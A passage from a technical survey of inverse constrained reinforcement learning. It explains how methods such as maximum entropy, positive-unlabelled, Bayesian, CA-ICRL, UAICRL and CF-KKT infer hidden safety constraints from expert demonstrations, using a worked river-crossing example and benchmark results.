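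Suppose each route at the fork has its own feasibility, and all three start at 0.5. The learner crosses the bridge on 73.0% of trips and the expert never does, so the gradient with respect to the logarithm of the bridge's feasibility is −0.730. For the detour it is 1 − 0.268 = +0.732, and for the marsh it is −0.002. Once the bridge's feasibility is close to zero, the learner takes the detour on 99.3% of trips, and the gradient for the marsh is −0.007. This gradient alone would slowly lower the marsh's feasibility too, but the sparsity term from the previous section counteracts it by penalising low feasibility.

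The complete method alternates between two tasks:

1. Train the learner to maximise the nominal reward while keeping the cost $1-\phi_\theta$ within a very small budget. A Lagrange multiplier sets the price of the cost.
2. Collect trajectories from the learner, compare them with the demonstrations, and update the feasibility function with the gradient and the sparsity term.

The budget can't be exactly zero because the network never outputs a feasibility of exactly 1, so even the expert's route has a slight cost.

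Training the learner is slow, so Anwar and colleagues update the constraint several times before each retraining. After the first update, the trajectories come from a learner that obeyed a slightly different constraint. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each state-action pair by its new feasibility divided by its old one. A pair whose feasibility has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 counts half as much. The correction becomes unreliable if the old and new policies differ too much, so the algorithm then stops updating the constraint until it has retrained the learner. Both the correction and the early stopping proved important in tests on the half cheetah.

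The derivation requires a learner that makes the random mistakes of the maximum entropy model. An entropy bonus is meant to produce these mistakes, but Anwar and colleagues list a bonus of zero for every experiment. Without the bonus, the learner has little reason to keep visiting low-reward places like the marsh, and if it never goes there, its trajectories provide no evidence about them. In practice, the method then relies mostly on routes that look better than the expert's, and much less on the mistakes the model predicts the expert will make.

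In the first test, an agent earned 3 points each time it moved onto a marked tile on a rectangular track. Its designers wanted it to drive round the track, but an agent trained only on the reward stepped back and forth onto one tile. Given a single 200-step demonstration of the intended behaviour, the method learned a constraint that prevented this shortcut. In two further tests, a simulated half cheetah and an ant earned reward for distance covered in any direction but could not go beyond a point 3 units behind the origin. The method performed as well as the expert in all three tests.

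### Random outcomes

The likelihood above is exact only when each action has a predictable result. When results are random, a model that scores whole trajectories does not separate the agent's choices from chance.

Suppose the bridge is closed and the traveller can take the detour, for a reward of 9, or a ferry. The ferry gives a reward of 12 when the current is favourable, but half the time it breaks down and gives 0. Its average reward is 6, so a competent traveller would usually take the detour. The trajectory model weights each outcome by its probability times $e^{r}$, which gives the ferry a weight of $0.5e^{12} + 0.5e^{0}$, or about 81,400, against 8,100 for the detour. It predicts that the traveller will take the ferry on 91% of trips, as if the traveller could choose the current. An observer using this model who saw the traveller avoid the ferry would wrongly conclude that it is forbidden.

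Causal entropy corrects this mistake. As the survey by Liu and colleagues explains, trajectory entropy measures the randomness of whole trajectories, whereas causal entropy adds up the randomness of the agent's actions, each given the state in which the agent chooses it:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

An agent that maximises reward plus this entropy compares actions by their expected results. The ferry now has a weight of $e^6$ against $e^9$, so its predicted share of trips falls to 4.7%. Banning the ferry would improve the fit by only 0.049 per trip, below Scobee and Sastry's threshold, so their stopping rule would leave it permitted.

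McPherson and colleagues introduced causal entropy to constraint inference in 2021, for environments with discrete states. Baert and colleagues extended the approach to continuous states in 2023.

Random outcomes also affect which demonstrations an observer sees. If a route has a 10% chance of sending the traveller somewhere forbidden, and the recordings include only successful trips, one in ten trips on that route will be missing. The route then looks safer and less popular than it is. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry correct for this by removing the bad outcomes from the predicted transitions and reducing the predicted frequency of the action accordingly.

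### Experts who may sometimes break the rule

Hard-constraint methods assume that everything an expert does is permitted, but this assumption fails when the constraint is soft. For example, the traveller with a budget of 0.25 crosses the bridge on a quarter of trips. The greedy algorithm cannot ban the bridge, because some demonstrations cross it.

The feasibility function can match this behaviour, but for the wrong reason. With the marsh left out, the maximum entropy learner crosses on a quarter of trips if the bridge's feasibility is about 0.12. This has the same effect as subtracting 2.1 points from the bridge's reward and, like the penalties discussed earlier, it no longer matches the behaviour when the rewards change.

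The method of Gaurav and colleagues (2022) keeps every learner policy it has trained. It looks for a cost function that makes the lowest average cost among these policies as high as possible while keeping the expert's average cost within a budget. It then trains a new policy under this cost function, adds it to the collection and repeats.

At the fork, the first learner has no constraint and always crosses the bridge. The algorithm then assigns the bridge the highest cost that keeps the expert's average cost at or below 0.25. Because the expert crosses on a quarter of trips, that cost is 1, with no cost on the detour. Under this cost and the same limit of 0.25, the next learner crosses on a quarter of its trips, as the expert does.

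This method needs reliable estimates of how often the expert takes each action, which a list of bans does not require. If the traveller happened to cross the bridge on five of ten recorded trips, the method would limit the bridge's cost to 0.5, and the next learner would cross half the time.

### Safe places that only the learner visits

A simpler approach than any of these is to train an ordinary classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's and treat its output as feasibility. With equal amounts of data from each, an ideal classifier gives a pair the score

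$$\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_L(s,a)},$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_L$ are the shares of time that the expert and the learner spend on it.

Suppose a safe approach road leads from the fork to the bridge. The learner takes this road to the bridge, while the expert takes the detour and uses neither. Both the road and the bridge get a score of 0, so the classifier forbids both. It has learned where the two policies differ, which is a larger area than the constraint covers.

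The classifier is also unhelpful once the learner copies the expert perfectly, because every pair they visit then scores 0.5, the usual boundary between permitted and forbidden. The likelihood gradient, by contrast, becomes zero at this point, so the constraint doesn't change. But the gradient doesn't solve the problem of the approach road. The learner uses the road exactly as often as the bridge, so the gradient pushes both equally toward being forbidden. Only the sparsity term, or a task in which the expert uses the road, can lead the algorithm to permit it.

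Anwar and colleagues found evidence that some learned constraints ban too much when they transferred constraints from the ant to two other robots, a point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from the likelihood method let the new agents reach expert-level performance. Agents using the classifier's constraint never violated the true one, but they got less reward than agents trained with no constraint. A second rival method, based on adversarial imitation learning, had matched the likelihood method on the original tasks but failed in the same way after the transfer.

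Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, propose treating the states on the learner's trajectories as unlabelled, since each may be either permitted or forbidden. Every state in a demonstration is known to be permitted. Learning from some confirmed positive examples and many examples of unknown status is called positive-unlabelled learning.

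Their first method assumes that every permitted state has the same chance $f$ of carrying a label, meaning that the example came from a demonstration. The chance that an example at state $s$ carries a label is then

$$P(\text{labelled}\mid s) = f\cdot P(\text{permitted}\mid s).$$

To estimate the left side, the method uses a classifier that separates demonstrations from learner data. A state is more likely permitted than not when this estimate is above $0.5f$, so the method lowers the boundary from 0.5 to $0.5f$. For example, the estimate is 0.5 on a road that the expert and the learner use equally. With $f = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.25, so the road is clearly permitted.

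The approach road still fails this test because its score is 0. Its absence from the demonstrations contradicts the assumption, which requires the expert and the learner to behave alike everywhere outside the forbidden region. The assumption does not suit a task with two separate routes, though it does suit one of Peng and Billard's tasks, in which a robot earns reward for following a wide circle but must stay inside a narrow strip.

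Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, call this assumption potentially unrealistic and replace it with one about distance. Their second method works in three steps:

1. Keep only those learner trajectories that earn clearly more reward than the demonstration from the same starting point.
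2. For each state on these trajectories, calculate the average distance to the nearest demonstrated states. Label the state forbidden if this distance exceeds a threshold.
3. Train a classifier on the demonstrated states and the states labelled forbidden, leaving out all the others.

A state near the expert's route therefore doesn't count as evidence for or against a constraint. The early part of the approach road is not banned because it is close to the fork, while the middle of the bridge is far enough away to count as forbidden. A long approach road would still produce false bans, and the method could miss a dangerous ditch right beside the expert's route. Peng and Billard partly address the second problem with an extra step that moves the inferred boundary closer to the demonstrations. They admit that choosing the threshold can be difficult. Setting it to zero would forbid nearly everything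 the expert did not visit.

To allow for imperfect experts, the first step keeps a trajectory only if $(1-\delta)$ times its reward is at least the expert's reward, where $\delta$ is a margin. At the fork, a margin of 10% barely keeps the bridge, since 0.9 × 10 = 9, and any larger margin would discard the only evidence of the constraint. With no margin, the step would treat even the expert's smallest mistakes as evidence.

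Both methods also deal with a problem that Peng and Billard call "constraint forgetting". Suppose the expert walks round a wide obstacle. The first learner cuts through the obstacle's left side, so the network learns to forbid that area. The next learner tries the right side and produces no data on the left, and as the network adjusts to the new data, it may permit the left side again. A list of bans doesn't have this problem because each ban is permanent. Peng and Billard store the states that seem most clearly forbidden in each round and reuse them in later rounds.

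In the reported experiments, both methods inferred more accurate constraints and produced safer policies than rival methods. The results cover three simulated environments for the first method and four for the second. In one example, a robot uses the second method to learn to keep away from cups on its way to a target.

### Results on a common benchmark

Early papers tested their algorithms on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. In their 2022 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested four methods on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. The robots had to stay on one side of a fixed position. One driving task limited the car's speed to 40 metres per second, and the other required it to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The driving tasks used 3,041 traffic scenarios from the HighD recordings.

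In the table, "classifier" is the simple approach described above, and "maximum entropy" is the method of Anwar and colleagues. "Adversarial" adds the logarithm of feasibility to the reward as a penalty and uses no separate constraint. "Variational" is the benchmark's own method, which learns a distribution over feasibility values instead of a single estimate. Each cell gives the share of 100 test runs that had a violation, then the average reward collected before any violation.

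| Task | Classifier | Adversarial | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 47%; 870 | 0%; 3,480 | 40%; 3,020 | 0%; 3,810 |
| Ant | 0%; 12,000 | 0%; 7,210 | 0%; 8,550 | 2%; 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 58%; 5.73 | 100%; 0.85 | 73%; 1.02 | 39%; 6.64 |
| Walker | 0%; 48.7 | 0%; 28.4 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93.4 |
| Swimmer | 84%; 141 | 42%; 578 | 88%; 63.7 | 59%; 191 |
| Highway speed | 33%; −0.29 | 14%; −19.3 | 31%; 0.97 | 24%; −0.90 |
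| Highway distance | 33%; 3.84 | 19%; −17.0 | 41%; 2.15 | 31%; 4.60 |

The variational method did best overall, but no method was consistently best. The adversarial method had the fewest violations on the highway but drove very poorly. The classifier had fewer violations than maximum entropy on four of the seven tasks and more on only two, so these results do not show maximum entropy's theoretical advantage. But all the agents performed the same tasks as the experts, so the benchmark did not test for the excessive bans that had caused trouble when Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints to new robots.

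Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on the half cheetah with expert data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained violations. The maximum entropy method coped best, although its performance dropped sharply at 80%. A feasibility function can take intermediate values, so a few violations only weaken the evidence for a ban, whereas a strict ban gives any violating demonstration a probability of zero. Adding random noise to the robot's movements did little harm until the noise became large. A moderate amount even reduced violations for the classifier and maximum entropy methods, because it led them to infer stricter constraints.

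On the highway, combining the speed and distance limits in one task left the violation rates about the same but reduced rewards considerably.

The benchmark is a limited test of constraint inference for two reasons. Its constraints are simple thresholds on a single quantity, and Peng and Billard found that the maximum entropy method did relatively poorly on curved or irregular boundaries. The demonstrations also may not earn the highest permitted reward. In some of the easier environments, ICRL agents outperformed agents trained with the true constraint using the experts' training procedure. If a learner can earn more reward than the expert without violating the constraint, an algorithm that treats extra reward as evidence of a violation will infer constraints that don't exist.

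### Learning from safe data alone

All the network-based methods so far let a learner try out routes that may be forbidden, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a real robot. ICSDICE, the offline method described earlier, avoids new trials but needs existing recordings of agents that may have broken the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) proposes a method called Counterfactual KKT, or CF-KKT, that learns the constraint from the expert's safe demonstrations alone. It combines two kinds of evidence.

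The first comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution of a constrained problem. Let $g(x)$ be a function that is positive where $x$ breaks the constraint and zero or negative where it doesn't. For a single decision $x$ with reward $r(x)$, the conditions are

$$\nabla r(x) = \lambda\nabla g(x), \qquad g(x)\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\, g(x)=0.$$

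If a driver holds a steady 100 km/h but would gain reward by going slightly faster, the driver must be at a limit, because otherwise they would speed up. The conditions then require a positive $\lambda$, which is possible only where $g(x) = 0$. If another driver chooses 80 km/h because fuel consumption makes any other speed less rewarding, the slope of the reward is zero at that speed, so $\lambda$ can be zero and the choice is not evidence of a limit. Like the reward-advantage test, the conditions therefore distinguish a prohibition from a lack of incentive, but they use only small changes to the expert's behaviour.

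The second kind of evidence comes from imagined alternatives to the expert's actions. CF-KKT uses the demonstrations to train a model that predicts how the robot moves. It takes a 24-step stretch of a demonstration, makes 64 versions with random changes to the actions, and uses the model to predict the result of each. It keeps the versions predicted to earn more reward than the expert's own actions, counting an estimate of the reward after the last step. The network then learns to give these versions a positive average value of $g$.

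Zhang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, such a stretch must contain a violation. If it contained none, the expert could have followed the altered actions for 24 steps, continued in the best permitted way, and earned more reward without breaking the constraint. That contradicts the assumption that the expert was optimal. The proof also assumes that the movement model and the estimate of future reward are exact, which the researchers do not expect in practice.

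This selection avoids part of the classifier's mistake. A safe place the learner visits counts as forbidden only if it lies on a stretch that beats the expert. Safe steps within a better stretch are still partly treated as forbidden, because the method trains on the average over all 24 steps. Zhang and colleagues checked how often this happens on five simulated robots. At least 92% of the selected stretches contained a violation, and 75% to 100% of the individual states in them were violations. For the half cheetah, which had to stay on one side of a fixed position, none of the stretches violated the limit at the first step, but 83% did by the last.

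An ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, shows why CF-KKT needs both kinds of evidence. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each version ranked permitted states above forbidden ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also measured the share of a test dataset that each version permitted.

Using only the imagined alternatives gave the best ranking of states, with an average score of 0.778, but the resulting constraint forbade every transition in the test data. Using only the KKT conditions gave a score of just 0.564, and the constraint usually permitted too much. The full method scored 0.749, and the share of the test data it permitted was off by about 12 percentage points on average. Another version labelled demonstrated states as permitted and the imagined alternatives as forbidden, much like an ordinary classifier. On an ant with a speed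 limit, the true constraint permitted 77% of the test data, the full method permitted 68%, and this other version permitted only 2%.

The main comparison was between CF-KKT and ICSDICE, on five robots with ten random seeds each. CF-KKT learned the constraint from about 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 transitions from other agents, which could include violations. The table gives the average number of violating steps in a 1,000-step test run.

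| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The new method also earned more reward on the second ant task and the hopper, and less on the other three. Results varied widely between seeds. On the ant with a speed limit, for example, ICSDICE's standard deviation was 117, larger than its average.

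Researchers tested whether the methods could recover the shape of a forbidden region in four two-dimensional mazes. The score was the area where the true and inferred regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. For every method, the researchers marked the 15% of the maze with the highest values as forbidden, so the test measured how well each method ranked locations but not whether it could infer the region's size.

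In the robot experiments with CF-KKT, Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint from expert data alone. They then trained the final policies on the larger dataset, which included unsafe data, after filtering out the transitions that the learned constraint forbade. This followed the procedure used for ICSDICE. A designer who has only safe demonstrations would need another way to train the policy.

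The method also relies on the movement model in situations the expert never demonstrated. For the robots, the random changes have a standard deviation of 2, but each action must stay between −1 and 1. If the expert keeps a control at zero, about 62% of the altered values end up at −1 or 1. The model has to predict the results of these actions using expert data that may contain few similar examples. An overly optimistic prediction would make a harmless action look like a forbidden one.

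## How sure to be about states no demonstration covers

A feasibility function returns a number for every state-action pair, including pairs that neither the expert nor the learner has tried. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest reading the number for a driving manoeuvre as the share of people who would judge it safe. Suppose a network outputs 0.5 for two manoeuvres. Of the 98 people who have judged the first, 49 called it safe. Nobody has judged the second, so its 0.5 reflects only the network's starting weights and what it learned from other manoeuvres. A few more opinions would hardly change the first value but could move the second close to 0 or 1.

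Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment itself, and no amount of data removes it. The ferry that breaks down half the time creates aleatoric uncertainty, since an observer who knows the exact breakdown rate still can't predict the next trip. Uncertainty about whether the marsh is forbidden is epistemic, because that question has a definite answer.

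A single feasibility value does not show how much evidence supports it. Even a value far from 0.5 may have little support, because a neural network can output 0.99 for a state far from all its training data.

### A probability for every set of bans

One remedy is to keep every possible constraint and assign each a probability. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) does this with a method called BICRL. It starts with a prior probability for each possible set of forbidden states and uses the demonstrations to compute a posterior, the probability of each set given the data.

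At the fork, suppose the observer knows that the detour is permitted and gives the other two routes an even chance of being forbidden. The maximum entropy model then gives these probabilities:

| Forbidden routes | Before any trips | After ten trips by the detour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.0001% |
| Marsh | 25% | 0.0001% |
| Bridge | 25% | 48.3% |
| Bridge and marsh | 25% | 51.7% |

Together, the rows show that the bridge is almost certainly forbidden, but they raise the probability that the marsh is forbidden only from 50% to 51.7%. If the observer had started at 10% for the marsh, it would have ended at about 11%, and the bridge would still be almost certainly forbidden. Such heavy dependence on the prior is a sign that the data contain little evidence about the marsh.

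Reporting only the most probable set in the table loses that information, because the set forbids both routes and doesn't show that one ban is far better supported than the other. Averaging over the sets gives the marsh a value of 0.517, which at least shows the doubt. BICRL can produce either summary, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey.

There are usually too many sets of bans to score one by one, so BICRL samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate to another and visits each in proportion to its probability. If 900 of 1,000 samples forbid a state, the estimated probability that it is forbidden is 90%. Each candidate also includes a penalty for entering a forbidden state.

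The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the expert's actions, each given the state in which the expert took it, so the data can be partial trajectories or even unconnected state-action pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues also claim that the method works with suboptimal demonstrations and stochastic environments, and they report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier algorithms produced.

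The posterior still depends on the assumed $\beta$, which measures how closely the expert pursues reward. If a ban on the marsh starts at even odds, 1,000 trips by the detour raise its probability to 99.9% if $\beta$ is 1, but only to 51% if $\beta$ is 2.

Another difficulty is the cost of computation, because scoring a new candidate means working out how an expert would behave under it. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) identify this repeated policy optimisation as the bottleneck in most constraint inference, and they avoid it by learning from preferences between trajectories. Their model needs only the rewards and costs of the trips being compared. Leaving out its adjustments for trip length and for a minimum margin, the probability that someone prefers the detour to the bridge is

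$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+e^{10-w}},$$

where $w$ is the penalty on the bridge. This is 27% with no penalty and 98% with a penalty of 5, so a stated preference for the detour favours the larger penalty. The method requires someone to rank the trips, and the recordings must include some worse ones. A ranking of bridge and detour trips would still leave the marsh unexamined.

### A distribution for each pair

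Sampling sets of states becomes impractical when states are continuous. In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues replace the single feasibility value of each state-action pair with a Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain number between 0 and 1. Its parameters are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and its mean is $\alpha_1/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$. One can read $\alpha_1-1$ as the number of observations in favour of permission and $\alpha_2-1$ as the number against. Beta(1,1) therefore represents no evidence and is flat, while Beta(50,50) represents 49 observations on each side and is concentrated around 0.5.

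A neural network takes in the pair and outputs both parameters. Its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(\mathcal{D}_E\mid\phi)\big]-\sum_{(s,a)\in \mathcal{D}}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_E$ is the set of demonstrations, $\mathcal{D}$ is the data used in the update, $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is the prior. The first term rewards distributions that make the demonstrations probable, and the second penalises each Beta distribution for moving away from the prior. This makes the method "variational": it searches a convenient family of distributions for one close to the true posterior.

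The second term covers only pairs in the data, so the formula doesn't directly keep the network near the prior at unvisited pairs. The network's output there is an extrapolation, and the Beta distribution could be narrow without evidence to justify it.

The spread also has to affect the agent's behaviour. The method sets the cost of a pair to $1-\phi$, with $\phi$ drawn from the pair's distribution. The average cost is 0.5 for both Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50), so an agent that responds only to average cost would treat them alike. Liu and colleagues write that their agent must satisfy all the sampled constraints, which would make it more careful where the distribution is wide. They credit this caution for the method's good results on the benchmark. But Subramanian and colleagues describe the method as returning the mean constraint, and object that a mean includes no measure of confidence.

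In a test on four 7-by-7 gridworlds, modelling uncertainty did not produce accurate constraints. Most of the benchmark's algorithms, including the variational one, learned policies that closely matched the expert's. But the constraints they recovered differed significantly from the true ones and in most settings forbade too many cells. The variational method's prior penalises unnecessary bans, but Liu and colleagues concede that this had limited effect.

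### Using the cautious end of the distribution

Subramanian and colleagues make the spread count by replacing the mean with a low quantile. The designer chooses a confidence level $\xi$, and the algorithm uses the value $\phi^*$ that the true feasibility exceeds with that probability:

$$P(\phi \ge \phi^*) = \xi.$$

At 90% confidence, $\phi^*$ is the 10% quantile, the point with a tenth of the distribution below it. The table compares the two distributions with a mean of 0.5:

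| Confidence level | Beta(1,1), no evidence | Beta(50,50), balanced evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.53 |

If the designer asks for 90% confidence, the unexamined option gets a much lower feasibility than the well-studied one, so an agent has far more reason to avoid it. The difference disappears at 50% and reverses below that, so at 30% the agent prefers the unexamined option.

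The method, called CA-ICRL, assigns the Beta distribution to a whole trajectory rather than a single pair. Its network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1 per comparison, which act as fractions of an observation for and against. Summing each number over all the demonstrations gives the distribution's two parameters, so more demonstrations can produce a narrower distribution.

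These comparisons are not always independent evidence. A hundred recordings of the detour provide little more information about the marsh than one does, but a network that counted each as even a tenth of an observation would count them as ten observations in total. The network has to learn to output nearly zero evidence both for and against a constraint when a demonstration is irrelevant.

The network learns little from the training objective about how sure to be. The objective is the maximum entropy likelihood with $\phi^*$ in place of the feasibility, so it depends on the Beta distribution only through that one quantile. Beta(50,50) and Beta(2.8,1) both have a 10% quantile of about 0.44, so the objective cannot distinguish them, although their means are 0.50 and 0.74 and the second contains less than two observations' worth of evidence. Which one the network learns depends on its design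 and the course of training, so its stated confidence needs an experimental check.

### When to stop collecting demonstrations

Designers can use the same method to decide whether they have enough data. They choose a confidence level and a target reward, then infer the constraint and train a policy that respects it. If the policy's reward is below the target, they collect more demonstrations and repeat.

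The rule works because caution about missing evidence reduces reward. Suppose a route becomes usable once its $\phi^*$ reaches 0.8, and each relevant demonstration counts as one full observation in its favour. After $n$ demonstrations the distribution is Beta($n+1$,1), and its 10% quantile is $0.1^{1/(n+1)}$. This is 0.10 with no demonstrations, 0.79 with nine and 0.81 with ten, so the designer needs ten demonstrations at 90% confidence, compared with five at 70%.

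Subramanian and colleagues tested this on the benchmark's two-legged walker with a confidence level of 80%. With 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, the share of runs with a violation eventually fell below 20% in all three cases, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. When they raised the target reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200, the method needed more demonstrations to reach it. In another experiment, using as many as 20,000 demonstrations was only slightly better than using 300.

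More demonstrations will not always fix a policy that misses its target. The true constraint may make the target impossible to meet, however many demonstrations the designer collects. New demonstrations may also repeat trips that leave the important question open, as they do for the marsh.

Checking repeatedly also weakens the guarantee, because a constraint that is too loose usually allows more reward and so is more likely to meet the target and end the search. As an extreme case, suppose each of five rounds has an independent 20% chance of producing a constraint that is too loose, and only such a constraint can reach the target. The designer then has a 67% chance of stopping with one, despite asking for 80% confidence in each round. Real rounds share most of their data, so the effect should be smaller. A designer could still guard against it by checking the final constraint on fresh demonstrations.

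### Was the confidence calibrated?

A confidence level is calibrated if it matches how often the claim is true. CA-ICRL is meant to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with the chosen probability. A direct test at a level of 70% would be to repeat the whole procedure with many fresh sets of demonstrations and measure how often the learned constraint forbids everything the true one does. This should happen in at least 70% of the runs, and a much higher share would mean that the method is more cautious than the chosen level requires.

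The main experiments instead measure the share of runs in which the trained policy broke the true constraint. Subramanian and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times on the benchmark's five robots and two highway tasks, with random noise added to the robots' movements. At a confidence level of 70%, CA-ICRL's violation rate during training fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum, where the other methods also did poorly. CA-ICRL had fewer violations on the pendulum than the other methods and generally earned more reward across the robots, though some of the pendulum differences were not statistically significant.

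In another test, they gave the walker 150 demonstrations and set the confidence level to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Violations and reward both fell as confidence rose, as intended, and the violation rate stayed within the limit each level implied.

A violation rate below 30% does not establish 70% confidence in the constraint. Under a constraint that is too loose, a policy may still avoid violating the true one because it has no reason to visit the states that are wrongly permitted. A policy can also violate a correct constraint because of noise or poor training. The limits are only upper bounds, so a method that never broke the rule would pass at every confidence level, including 30%, where the limit is a violation rate of 70%.

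An appendix comes closer to a calibration test. The researchers simulated 500 trajectories for each robot, half of them permitted, and sorted them into five bins by the feasibility the network predicted. They then measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by bin size. If the network predicts 0.9 for 100 of the 500 trajectories and only 80 are permitted, the gap is 0.1 and that bin adds 0.02 to the error. CA-ICRL had a lower error than the variational method on four robots and a similar one on the pendulum.

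This is good evidence that its feasibility values are more accurate than the rival's. The researchers ran the method only at a 70% confidence level and did not check how often the inferred constraint was strict enough, so the results do not test the confidence level. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee a policy free of violations. It is also slow, because it compares every trajectory from the learner with every demonstration. The robot experiments took an average of 80 hours on a machine with two A100 graphics processors.

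### Can invented trajectories fill the gap?

*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For randomness in the environment, its method, UAICRL, limits the average cost over the worst outcomes instead of over all outcomes. A route with a cost of 1 on one trip in ten and 0 on the rest has an average cost of 0.1, within a budget of 0.25. Its average over the worst quarter of trips is 0.4, so the stricter rule excludes it.

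The measure of epistemic uncertainty is how much a constraint network would learn from seeing the true label of a trajectory. Randomly switching off parts of the network creates several versions of it, and comparing their outputs gives an estimate. The measure can distinguish two cases that both average to a feasibility value of 0.5. If every version outputs 0.5, the measure is zero. If half output 0 and half output 1, it is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

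UAICRL tries to reduce this disagreement by adding generated trajectories to the training data:

1. Train one generator on the expert's trajectories and another on the learner's. Each earns a reward of 1 for finishing in a state where a recorded trajectory from its own group finished, and nothing otherwise.
2. Build new trajectories step by step. Each generator assigns a "flow" to every action and chooses actions with a larger flow more often.
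3. Label trajectories from the expert's generator as permitted and those from the learner's as forbidden.
4. Update the constraint network on the recorded and generated trajectories together.

A generated trajectory's label depends only on which generator produced it, and no one observes whether the trajectory is permitted. At the fork, all three routes end at the same destination, so the expert's generator would earn the same reward for a trajectory that crosses the bridge as for one that takes the detour. Only the patterns it learned from the expert's recorded steps can keep its trajectories off the bridge.

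Generated data adds an assumption that trips resembling the expert's are permitted, but it adds no observations, because the generators learn from the same recordings as the constraint network. The assumption is often reasonable. If an expert crosses an open field along two nearby lines, a path between them is probably permitted too, and a generated example can stop the network from banning it. Xu and Liu show a gridworld in which a generated trajectory, absent from the expert's data, helped remove unnecessary bans that the maximum entropy method had inferred. But if a ditch ran between the two lines in the field, the same assumption would label a path through it as permitted.

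The measure of disagreement can also fall without anyone learning more about whether a trajectory is permitted. Part of the training objective rewards each version of the network for outputs near 0.5 on unfamiliar trajectories. If versions that output 0 and 1 all move to 0.5, the measure drops from one bit to zero.

The method performed well. Xu and Liu compared it with the benchmark's algorithms in three gridworlds where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's choice. Each cell below gives the violation rate, then the reward collected before any violation, when random actions occurred 1% of the time.

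| Method | Gridworld 1 | Gridworld 2 | Gridworld 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 33%; 0.451 | 19%; 0.716 | 58%; 0.125 |
| Adversarial | 43%; 0.032 | 29%; 0.109 | 78%; 0.000 |
| Maximum entropy | 53%; 0.244 | 33%; 0.532 | 63%; 0.033 |
| Variational | 35%; 0.537 | 33%; 0.310 | 45%; 0.051 |
| UAICRL | 13%; 0.650 | 9%; 0.683 | 34%; 0.359 |

UAICRL had the lowest violation rate in all three gridworlds, and again when the researchers cut random actions to 0.1%. It earned the most reward in five of the six comparisons. But in the third gridworld, its violation rate was 38% at the lower noise level. On a 20-step route, a random action would occur on about 2% of trips, so random actions can't explain most of the violations. The agent must have had either the wrong constraint or a policy that didn't satisfy the right one.

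These results don't show how much the generated data helps, because UAICRL also uses the stricter cost rule. Xu and Liu tested one version without generated trajectories and another without the stricter rule on the five simulated robots, using four random seeds. Each generally beat the older methods in most environments, which suggests that both parts help. In a separate test on the half cheetah, they gave the agents the true constraint instead of having them infer it. The version with the stricter rule still broke the constraint less often in most cases than the version that limited average cost. Some of UAICRL's advantage therefore comes from more careful control under a given constraint, rather than from knowing more about states the expert never visited.

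## Exploring where the expert never went

Uncertainty about the marsh does no harm while the detour is open. Suppose the river then rises and slowly floods the detour, lowering its reward from 9 to 7, then 5, then 3. The marsh track still brings a reward of 4, so its reward advantage over the detour rises from −5 to +1. Once the detour is worth less than 4, the marsh track, a non-critical pair, becomes the most attractive option left. An agent that has learned only the ban on the bridge then switches to the marsh, although it has learned nothing new about it.

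### Two ways to be wrong about the marsh

Once the detour is completely under water, the agent can either cross the marsh or stay at home for a reward of 0, as after the landslide in the earlier example. An agent that avoids every place the expert never visited gives up 4 points on each trip when the marsh would have been harmless, but one that enters any place not shown to be forbidden may end up in quicksand.

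Which error is worse depends on how likely a hazard is and how much damage it would do. Let $p$ be the probability of a hazard and $L$ the damage, measured in points of reward. Entering the marsh has an expected value of $4(1-p) - Lp$, which is positive only if

$$p < \frac{4}{4+L}.$$

Entering is worthwhile when the probability $p$ is below 10% if the damage is 36 points, or below 1% if it is 396 points. The old recordings help little in estimating $p$, since ten trips by the detour raised a 50% prior only to 51.7% in the earlier calculation.

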